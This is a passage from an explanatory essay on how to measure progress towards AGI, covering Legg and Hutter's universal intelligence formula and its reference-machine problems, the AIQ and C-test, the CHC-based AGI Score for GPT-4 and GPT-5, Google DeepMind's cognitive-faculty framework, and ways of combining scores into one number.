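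Adams and colleagues therefore adopted Nilsson's goal of automating most paid work as the end point, and encouraged precise measures of specific abilities. For the milestones before that point, they drew a map with two axes taken from theories of child development. One axis follows Jean Piaget's stages, from a baby learning to handle objects to a teenager reasoning about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's work on how children learn from other people and from tools such as language and books. They placed each milestone between birth and adulthood by the level of human development it requires, and set no fixed route from one to the next.

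A map like this is useful for machines that acquire abilities in roughly the same order as children, but language models acquire them in a different order. They could pass university exams while robots still struggled with household chores a ten-year-old can do. The judgement about measurement has held up better, though it applied only to "this stage of AGI development". It is a good reason to report a profile of abilities unless there is a principled way to weight them.

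### A formula for universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed such a weighting five years earlier. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

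The terms have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up, sees the coins, and gets a dollar if it was right.
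- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward in each is never more than 1. There are infinitely many of them.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, averaged over everything that depends on chance. It lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself.
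- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Some environments must count more than others, because equal weights over infinitely many environments would not give a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58. Under this weighting, agents that assume simple patterns collect more reward on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

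The formula gives sensible results for some simple agents. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A simple program that records which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit basic patterns in many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with events so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

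No one knows where humans fall on this scale. Legg and Hutter suggest that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. So even an exact score would not measure how far a system was from AGI in the sense of human-level breadth and ability. AIXI has the maximum score, but no score on the scale represents AGI.

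### How the choice of computer changes the order

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine, the theoretical computer that runs the program. Suppose there are only two environments, X and Y. Agent A has an expected reward of 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y. Agent B has an expected reward of 0.5 in X and 0.9 in Y.

If X has a complexity of 3 bits and Y has 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116, and agent B scores 0.5/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.091. On a different reference machine, X might have 5 bits and Y might have 3.

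| | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score with X at 3 bits and Y at 5 | Score with X at 5 bits and Y at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.128 |

B is now far ahead of A, although the agents and environments have not changed. This is much worse than switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which changes the numbers but not which of two rooms is warmer. Real programming languages also favour different environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a machine resembling Lisp would give more weight to environments that can be described compactly as lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules.

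Any universal machine can run programs written for any other if it first receives a translator, so changing the reference machine alters every complexity by at most the length of the translator. This limit isn't much help because the formula uses complexity as an exponent. A difference of ten bits hardly matters when judging whether a million-bit string is random, but it can change the weight of an environment by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter knew that the order of agents could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple.

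In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the effect can be as bad as possible, even for AIXI. They start with an AIXI agent built for one reference machine and find its first action. They then define an environment in which that action leads to zero reward for ever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. Finally, they choose a second reference machine that gives this environment almost all the weight, say 99.9 per cent. On the second machine, the AIXI agent scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. All other environments are still included, but with a thousandth of their former weight, which is equivalent to making each about ten bits more complex.

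No agent that acts without randomness can score between 0.001 and 0.999 on such a machine, so a measure designed to be graded becomes a pass-or-fail test of one action. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Nobody would choose these reference machines for a real test, since they exist only to make a particular agent look good or bad. But excluding them requires a rule for which machines are natural, and the theory does not supply one. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how often universal machines simulate one another in the long run, but no stable distribution exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from an agreed standard machine, but somebody has to choose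 the standard.

The preference for simplicity also causes a problem on ordinary machines. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or fewer, although almost all environments are more complex than that. If the shortest program for an environment with the rules of chess and a competent opponent were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to the score, a decimal with 301 zeros between the point and the first nonzero digit. Most tasks that people care about are probably more complex than chess.

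### A definition that nobody can compute

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence. To find an environment's complexity, a tester would have to show that no shorter program describes it. This would mean running all the shorter programs, but some never stop, and Turing proved that no general method can identify those in advance. Universal intelligence is also a sum over infinitely many environments.

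Legg and Hutter accept this and argue that a definition does not have to be a practical test. They compare it with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check this completely, so in practice they look for many particular regularities. If they defined randomness by those checks instead, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. The comparison is fair, but it means that universal intelligence is defined without being operationalised. Nobody can observe an agent's exact score, so a claim about it cannot be falsified.

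*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests two ways to make the measure computable. One is to restrict the set of environments, for example to games. The other is to replace complexity with a quantity that also counts how long a program takes to run. Programs that never stop are then no longer a problem, because a tester can abandon any program once it has run too long to be the simplest.

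### Testing agents in random environments

Legg and Veness made the measure practical by drawing a random sample of environments. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), uses BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, to which they added a ninth to produce random outcomes. Each randomly generated program serves as an environment that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Short programs come up more often than long ones, because each further bit halves the chance of a particular program. The sampling thus applies the weights automatically, without anyone having to calculate an environment's complexity.

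To keep running time manageable, the test stops any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action, which affects about a tenth of programs. Rewards run from −100 to +100. The test uses each program twice, once with the signs of the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero.

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them in 10,000 sampled environments. From the lowest score to the highest, with 100,000 rounds of interaction in each environment, the order was:

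1. Random, which chooses its actions at random
2. Freq, which works out the average reward for each action and ignores everything else it observes
3. Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation
4. Q(λ), which passes information about rewards back to earlier actions more quickly
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own rate of learning
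6. MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans ahead.

Legg and Veness expected this order. With fewer rounds, the agents scored lower. MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, while the others stayed in the same order. MC-AIXI also scored higher when it planned more before each action. Changes to the size of the symbol set, the order of the output and the time limit made no important difference.

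These results show that a sampled version of the theory can rank learning programs sensibly and place each one on a scale. They are weaker evidence that the scale measures intelligence. The scores matched what the researchers already knew about which agents were more sophisticated, but the researchers did not check whether AIQ scores predicted performance outside the test, and they did not test any people. The environments were very small, and almost 40 per cent of the environment programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness call dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem, and accept that one machine and some minor variations on it are only one data point.

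### Puzzles with a calculated difficulty

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had already used complexity in a test that people could take. The C-test, which he published with Neus Minaya-Collado in 1998, consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests. Among the items that Legg and Hutter reproduce, the sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and the next letter is g, because the letters alternate between a series that goes backwards through the alphabet and one that goes forwards two letters at a time.

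This measure of complexity includes running time, so a computer can calculate it. The test also uses only sequences for which one explanation is much simpler than all the others, which makes the answers less sensitive to the reference machine. According to Legg and Hutter, the results for people were intuitively reasonable. A major advantage of the method is that each item has a difficulty in bits before anyone attempts it, whereas most tests infer difficulty from how many people or systems fail. But Legg and Veness report that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs. The method therefore cannot cover tasks as complex as a day's office work. It also leaves out exploration, because the person or program taking the test only has to continue a pattern, without acting to find something out.

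In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a universal intelligence test that would work for machines, animals and extraterrestrials. Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then compared people with a simple Q-learning program in small interactive environments with three, six or nine states. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip. People did no better than the program.

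The test is much more likely to have poor construct validity as a measure of general intelligence than to show that a program that fills in a table of expected rewards is as intelligent as a person. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. The test was unbiased in the sense that it did not depend on human language or culture, but people use their knowledge of both to deal with new situations.

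### General over which tasks?

Some researchers object that general intelligence cannot exist, so there is nothing to put on a scale. They often cite the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that no method beats any other when the results are averaged equally over all possible problems. For example, suppose a program is given the first three digits of a four-digit binary sequence and has to predict the last. Each of the eight possible beginnings continues with 0 in one sequence and with 1 in another, so any prediction rule is right for eight of the 16 possible sequences and wrong for the other eight.

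Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorems to argue that AGI, defined as success at everything computable, is not feasible. They add that a system with finite energy and an infinite number of tasks would have almost no energy for each. They also do not think humans are general. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program. In their view, people seem general to themselves because they do not notice the tasks they cannot do.

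Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They claim that the brain is general because, given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people always have limited time and memory, and that under realistic limits they can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

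That is true, but most possible problems interest no one. They include every list that assigns a random digit to each 20-digit number, which can be learned only by memorising it. The energy argument also assumes that each task needs separate learning, but someone who learns arithmetic can use it in bookkeeping, carpentry and physics. The theorems apply only when all problems count equally. If repeating sequences are more common in the world than non-repeating ones, a program that predicts repetition will be right more than half the time. Legg and Hutter defend their own measure this way, as it gives simple environments more weight.

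The LessWrong post *General intelligence test* accepts that no algorithm can do well in every environment and concludes that generality is a matter of degree. It suggests looking for systems that do not behave stupidly in an unfamiliar environment. One commenter objected that people would also behave stupidly in a world where whatever had happened before became less likely to happen again. Another replied that the no-free-lunch theorems are relevant only if such worlds matter, and wondered whether one could physically exist.

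The objection therefore holds against claims of unlimited generality, but it does not rule out a scale for a stated range of tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* reaches a similar conclusion formally. It argues that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until the claimant specifies the family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to measure performance, and the limits on time, computing power and other resources. François Chollet also defines intelligence relative to a scope of tasks, as efficiency in learning new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the concept of AGI with that of AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, but somebody would still have to decide which tasks are important.

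*The Relativity of AGI* also proves that a system can lose its AGI status after an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks. This is a serious problem for a pass-or-fail test but a minor one for a graded measure. Suppose the pass mark is 95 per cent and a system scores 95. If the testers replace one task in every thousand with a task the system always fails, its score can fall to 94.9 and it no longer passes. But when each task is scored between 0 and 1, changing a thousandth of the tasks moves the average by at most a thousandth.

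Larger changes in the weights can still reverse the order of two systems, as they did for agents A and B. The invented test of desk work had five tasks of each kind, which gave every kind of work the same weight. An employer might prefer to weight each kind by the hours staff spend on it. No theory can show that one of these choices is correct, but testers can announce their weights in advance and publish the score for each kind of work, so anyone who prefers different weights can recalculate the total.

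## Test batteries modelled on human cognitive abilities

Psychologists have measured human mental ability for more than a century, and two recent proposals apply their work to AI. Each divides general intelligence into ten abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and tests a system on all of them. The lists come from research on people rather than from what current AI systems do well. Aguilera Briones considers this an advantage of the older proposal, because a system cannot pass by excelling only at the abilities that suit it, and nobody can shorten the list after seeing the results without announcing the change.

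### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The older proposal's list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed this theory through factor analysis, a statistical method used to look for a small number of hidden abilities that could explain the scores on many tests.

Suppose 1,000 people take three verbal tests and three tests of mentally rotating shapes. Scores on the verbal tests correlate strongly with one another, and so do scores on the shape tests, but the correlation between a verbal test and a shape test is weaker. A natural explanation is that two hidden abilities, or factors, underlie the scores. A test's loading is the correlation between its scores and the factor behind it. If every test has a loading of 0.8, two verbal tests correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the two factors correlate with each other at 0.5, a verbal test and a shape test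 correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. In practice, researchers work backwards from the correlations to the factors and loadings that best reproduce them.

To explain the correlation between the two factors, the researcher can repeat the analysis on the factors themselves. With enough tests, this produces a hierarchy with narrow abilities at the bottom, such as remembering a list of words, then broad abilities, such as memory as a whole, and a general factor at the top. Raymond Cattell and his student John Horn developed a model of the broad abilities, starting from the difference between solving unfamiliar problems and using acquired knowledge. In 1993, John Carroll published a three-level hierarchy based on more than 460 sets of test data. Later psychologists, including Kevin McGrew, combined the two models. According to *A Definition of AGI*, almost all the major intelligence tests that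 clinicians give to individuals had moved towards designs based on the combined model by the 2000s.

Factor analysis can only find abilities in which people differ. If everyone remembered yesterday's conversation equally well, scores on a test of it would not correlate with anything, and no factor would appear. CHC theory therefore describes how people differ, and it may omit abilities that a mind needs but that everyone has to the same degree.

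### The AGI Score

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025 with 32 co-authors, including McGrew, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and level of its mental abilities. The definition doesn't require physical skills. It also leaves out economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions.

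Hendrycks and his co-authors chose ten abilities that correspond closely to the broad abilities in CHC theory, and made each worth ten points out of 100. By their definition, a system that scores 100 points is an AGI. The table shows their results for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
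| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story from two days earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
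| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech with background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Respond as soon as a blue flash appears | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58 points. Ten of the 30 points separating GPT-5 from GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 did not have when it was tested, and another 13 came from reasoning and mathematics.

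The most striking result is that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. The tester gives the system something to remember, such as a limerick, a phone number or the hobbies of several fictional people, and asks about it in a new session after the system has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Some tasks use a week's worth, including one in which the system has to keep following a user's punctuation preferences without a reminder. The system cannot use search or other external tools. Both models could use information from the current conversation, but they did not carry it over to the next one.

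No one appears to have published scores for any system released in 2026. In August 2026, the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the method's best-known score was for a model that was already a year old.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, estimates a 50 per cent chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. This is a much clearer forecast than "AGI by 2028". But "halfway" is misleading if it suggests that half the work remains. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps but long-term memory storage to need a breakthrough, so going from 90 to 100 could take longer than going from 57 to 90.

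### How a system earns its points

Induction, the ability to find the rule behind a set of examples, is worth four of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning. Hendrycks and his co-authors test it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which a grid of patterns has one piece missing. They have two private sets of puzzles, each in two versions, one in pictures and one in words. For each version, they average the system's percentiles relative to a human population across the two sets. The system earns no points for an average below the 50th percentile, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two points at the 90th or above.

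A system that reached the 94th and 90th percentiles on the verbal versions and the 45th and 35th on the picture versions would average 92 and 40. It would earn two points for the verbal versions and none for the picture versions. GPT-5 also got two of the four points, probably for the verbal versions. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models do better than most people when given the puzzles as text, but worse than most people when given them as pictures.

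Most other abilities have similar steps, some of them very large. A system gets the four points for avoiding invented facts only if its hallucination rate is below 5 per cent on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. GPT-5's rate was over 30 per cent. A successor that cut it to 6 per cent would be far more reliable but would still get none of the four points. A system gets the two points for visual reasoning only if it scores above 80 per cent on each of five benchmarks. On part of one of these, a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, the Center for AI Safety measured GPT-5 at 70.8 per cent, compared with 43.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o and an average of 88.9 per cent for people. Despite this large improvement, GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning.

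The score can also rise while important weaknesses remain. A system gets both points for science if it earns the top grade in any two of the American AP exams in physics, chemistry and biology, so it could know no physics at all. The AGI Score is a graded measure made up of many small pass-or-fail tests, so a small improvement near a threshold could raise it by two or three points, and a large improvement might not change it. It is still useful for comparing models as different as GPT-4 and GPT-5.

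### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues published their framework in March 2026. They drew on cognitive science and neuroscience as well as on psychological testing, and arrived at a different list of ten:

- Perception: taking in information from images, sound or text
- Generation: producing text, speech, movements or computer actions
- Attention: focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions
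- Learning: acquiring new knowledge and skills
- Memory: keeping information over time
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions
- Metacognition: knowing how reliable one's own thinking is, and adjusting it
- Executive functions: planning, holding back impulses and switching between approaches
- Problem solving: finding solutions in a particular field
- Social cognition: understanding other people and responding appropriately

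The last two are composites, because they use several of the other faculties together. Research on human minds evidently does not settle which ten abilities to test, since this list differs from the one used for the AGI Score. Speed and mathematics each account for a tenth of the AGI Score, but neither is a faculty here. Burnell and colleagues think testers should measure speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate category for social ability, and argue that their tests of common sense, facial expressions and reasoning about other people's beliefs already cover it.

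Under the protocol, testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The tasks should be private, and independent auditors should check both the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs tasks in several formats and at several levels of difficulty, because a system may score well by being good at multiple-choice questions, for example, rather than at reasoning.

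The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no total. A system might be at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning, and readers can see both without accepting anyone's weighting of the abilities. The AGI Score can hide such a weakness, so *A Definition of AGI* recommends publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

The three profiles that Burnell and colleagues published are of hypothetical systems. One has serious weaknesses, one beats the human median on every faculty, and one beats the best person in the sample on every faculty. The framework has not yet produced a publicly checkable profile of a real system, so it is better described as a plan for a measure.

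### The competition to write the missing tests

Many of the tests needed do not exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good benchmarks for other faculties are public, so systems may have seen the questions. Google DeepMind therefore launched a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests. According to the announcement by Burnell and colleagues, entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design tests for executive functions or any of the four faculties with large gaps. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

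*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) presents one entrant's test of executive functions, which is meant to tell genuine problem solving apart from patterns remembered from training. The results came out on 1 June, according to nocode.tech's *AI slop just won $25,000 from DeepMind*. One of the grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The site also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. The complaints are a reason to want the independent checks that the framework calls for, although how a test was written doesn't determine whether it is any good. Somebody still has to validate the competition's candidate tests, keep the questions private and collect human scores.

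### Which people to compare with

"Human level" means different things in the two proposals. Burnell and colleagues want a sample broad enough to show the full range of human ability, but they also want to predict performance in situations that require adult knowledge and formal education. They compromise on a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They do not name a country, although the share of adults who meet this condition varies widely around the world.

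The choice of comparison group can change whether a system scores above the human median. Suppose the adults in a broad sample average 100 on a reasoning test, university graduates average 110, and both groups have a standard deviation of 15. If scores follow a bell curve, a system that scores 107 beats 68 per cent of the broad sample but only 42 per cent of the graduates.

The "well-educated adult" in *A Definition of AGI* is a less definite group, and the standard varies between abilities. A system has to match the average well-educated adult on the speed tests, but it needs to reach the 90th percentile of a human population for full marks on the pattern puzzles. The top grade in an AP exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or above, but only among those who chose to take it. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that 100 points represents a "highly proficient" person who has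 mastered everything in the test, rather than simply somebody with a degree. They give no AGI Score for any actual person, but most graduates would probably fall short of 100.

A similar problem affects the profiles. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses", but by this standard most people have them too. If scores on the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is higher, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, it would be only one person in 11. A lower minimum, such as the 10th percentile on every faculty, would be a fairer test of whether a system has the breadth of an ordinary human mind.

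### Whether the human map fits machines

In people, scores on reasoning puzzles are good predictors of scores on many other mental tests. *A Definition of AGI* accepts that this may not be true of AI, and gives every ability the same weight because nobody knows how important each one is in a machine. Equal weighting is reasonable, but it does not show that the categories of ability are right.

One possible defence of these batteries is that they don't have to describe how machines work. If AGI means AI with the breadth of a human mind, a list of human abilities specifies the target. Burnell and colleagues take this view, and measure what a system can do rather than how it does it. They expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to AI and some AI abilities, such as perceiving the world with laser sensors, to have no human equivalent, and they plan to revise the list.

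The defence works for the list but not for the individual tests. As Mitchell points out about the bar exam, a machine's score may not carry over to other tasks as a person's does. Someone who can remember 15 words two days later can probably remember a shopping list too, because human memory works in much the same way for both, but a machine might have a special mechanism for word lists. Scores already fail to carry over fully between two versions of the pattern puzzles. The best models score 15 to 40 points higher on the text version than on the picture version, according to Khoja and Hiscott, who suspect that the models' visual perception is at fault rather than their reasoning. In ARC-AGI, a related set of visual puzzles, enlarging the grids made models do much worse, though people would hardly notice the change.

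Some human tests make little sense for machines. In the Stroop task, people have to name the ink colour of a printed word. They are slower when the word is the name of a different colour, because they can't help reading it. *A Definition of AGI* requires this delay to be less than 90 milliseconds, as part of a test of how quickly a system can name things. A system that took ten seconds to name each colour would meet the requirement if the words didn't affect its speed.

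Researchers could look for a structure in machines by applying factor analysis to the scores of many AI systems. However, *A Definition of AGI* cites studies by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac and by Richard Ren and colleagues which found that many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computing power used to train them. This could create a general factor with little psychological meaning. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using the literature on human testing, where researchers have long argued over what a general factor means.

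### Two graders, two scores

*A Definition of AGI* does not set fixed questions, so a human grader decides whether the system can do each task, using a description, examples and often a benchmark with a pass mark. Several parts have examples but no pass mark, including probability, calculus, image and video generation, and the quality of the system's voice. These four parts are worth ten points in total, and GPT-5 scored eight. Two graders could disagree about whether a synthetic voice sounds natural or robotic without either making a mistake.

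Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that different graders will give different scores, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement was reasonable. They argue that fixed benchmarks usually cover only part of an ability, and that developers sometimes train on the questions. A task description stays useful for longer because graders can reword the questions. For most of the benchmarks named in the paper, good results are necessary but not sufficient to earn the points.

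This makes the score harder to game, but it also makes claims about the score harder to refute. If one grader gives a system 96 and another gives it 91, Khoja's forecast is right by one score and wrong by the other. Graders could reduce the problem by publishing their questions and the system's answers, grading answers without knowing which system or person produced them, and reporting how often they agree. The forecaster could also name the graders in advance. Aguilera Briones points out that the definition also does not say whether performing well when prompted is enough.

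Some parts of the score are much more definite. The claim that a system has no long-term memory storage would be false if the system could repeat a new phone number in a fresh session after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Almost any two graders would agree on whether it had repeated the number.

The DeepMind protocol depends less on the grader, since everyone takes the same tasks and an outside party checks the results. However, its results can still vary because AI systems can give very different answers to the same question on different attempts. Burnell and colleagues want testers to report this uncertainty. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) criticises the AGI Score for testing each system only once. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) introduced a later Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 prompts that addresses this problem directly.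 *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes it as a check on whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time. The benchmark measures reliability but doesn't provide the missing cognitive profiles.

### A ceiling at human level

GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. A successor that proved important new theorems would still get the same ten points for mathematics. Percentiles have the same limit, because a system cannot outscore more than 100 per cent of the people in the sample. The top of the range is also difficult to measure. In a sample of 500 people, only five are above the 99th percentile, so a different sample could put that mark in a noticeably different place.

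For a measure of progress towards AGI, the ceiling is mostly an advantage. Without it, a system could make up for having no memory by being superhuman at mathematics, which would defeat the purpose of testing for breadth. *A Definition of AGI* says it measures human-level AI, and uses a separate term, superintelligence, for systems that greatly exceed people in almost every area. The ceiling is more of a drawback for someone who wants to know how powerful a system is, because two systems that score 70 could differ enormously in areas where both have full marks, including areas that matter for safety. The paper lists AI that can engineer a pandemic or carry out cyberwarfare as separate categories, which could arrive before or after AGI.

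### From faculties to real work

Neither proposal claims to predict job performance, and *A Definition of AGI* says its score does not directly predict automation. A system can use a strength to make up for a weakness, for example by keeping a whole project in a very long conversation because it cannot store it in memory. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this a "capability contortion" and think it will fail on tasks that take days or weeks. If they are wrong, a system could do an office employee's work for months and still score zero on long-term memory storage.

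Burnell and colleagues see good theoretical reasons to expect a link. A system that cannot plan should struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding should struggle in complicated dealings with people. But they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown it, and recommend testing a system on the actual work before using it, whatever its profile.

Researchers could check the link by choosing systems with different profiles and predicting which jobs each would fail at. If planning is a real faculty in machines, a system with a low planning score should do worse at organising a conference than one with a low score for social cognition, and the order should reverse when they handle angry customers' complaints. If one system did better at everything, or the failures had no relation to the profiles, the ten scores would add little to a general ranking of AI systems. This study would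 need finished tests for both faculties, which were among those Google DeepMind was still asking the public to write in 2026.

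## Turning many test scores into one number

The simplest way to combine several scores is to average them, as *A Definition of AGI* does with its ten abilities. An average treats points as interchangeable. GPT-5 got all ten points for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, but a system with five points for each and the same scores elsewhere would have the same average. Whether that system would be as close to AGI as GPT-5 depends on how far a strength can make up for a weakness.

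### Generalised means

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the average with a family of generalised means. If the scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is:

*M*(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* sets how much high scores offset low ones. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more, and as *p* falls without limit the result approaches the lowest score. A system that scores 50 on both of two tests gets 50 from all four methods, while one that scores 90 and 10 gets 50 from the average, 30 from the geometric mean, 18 from the harmonic mean and 10 from the minimum.

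Fourati plots *M*(*p*) for every exponent from −1 to 1 and divides the area under the curve by the width of the range. The result is lower than the average of the scores unless they are all equal. On the scores from the first version of *A Definition of AGI*, this method lowers GPT-4 from 27 per cent to 7 and GPT-5 from 58 to 24.

These results depend heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5's ten scores, as percentages of full marks, were 90, 100, 100, 70, 50, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so he replaces the zero with a very small floor. As fractions, the other nine scores multiply to 0.009072. With a floor of 0.0001 per cent, or 0.000001, the product of all ten is 0.000000009072, and its tenth root is 0.157, or about 16 per cent. With a floor of 1 per cent, the tenth root is 0.394, or about 39 per cent. The higher floor more than doubles the result,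 even though no test could tell an ability of 0.0001 per cent from one of 1 per cent.

The table applies the formula to GPT-5 with both floors, and to a hypothetical successor that Fourati describes. The successor scores 30 per cent on long-term memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5.

| Rule | GPT-5, floor of 0.0001% | GPT-5, floor of 1% | Successor with 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
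| Average (*p* = 1) | 58 | 58 | 61 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 50 | 52 | 58 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 16 | 39 | 55 |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0 | 21 | 53 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 9 | 50 |
| Area under the curve | 24 | 36 | 55 |

The area under the curve is less sensitive to the floor than the geometric mean is, but it still rises by half. The floor's definition is also unclear. Fourati sets it at 10^(−6) and describes scores as running from 0 to 100, which would make GPT-5's geometric mean about 10 per cent, but his published figure of 16 per cent fits only if scores run from 0 to 1.

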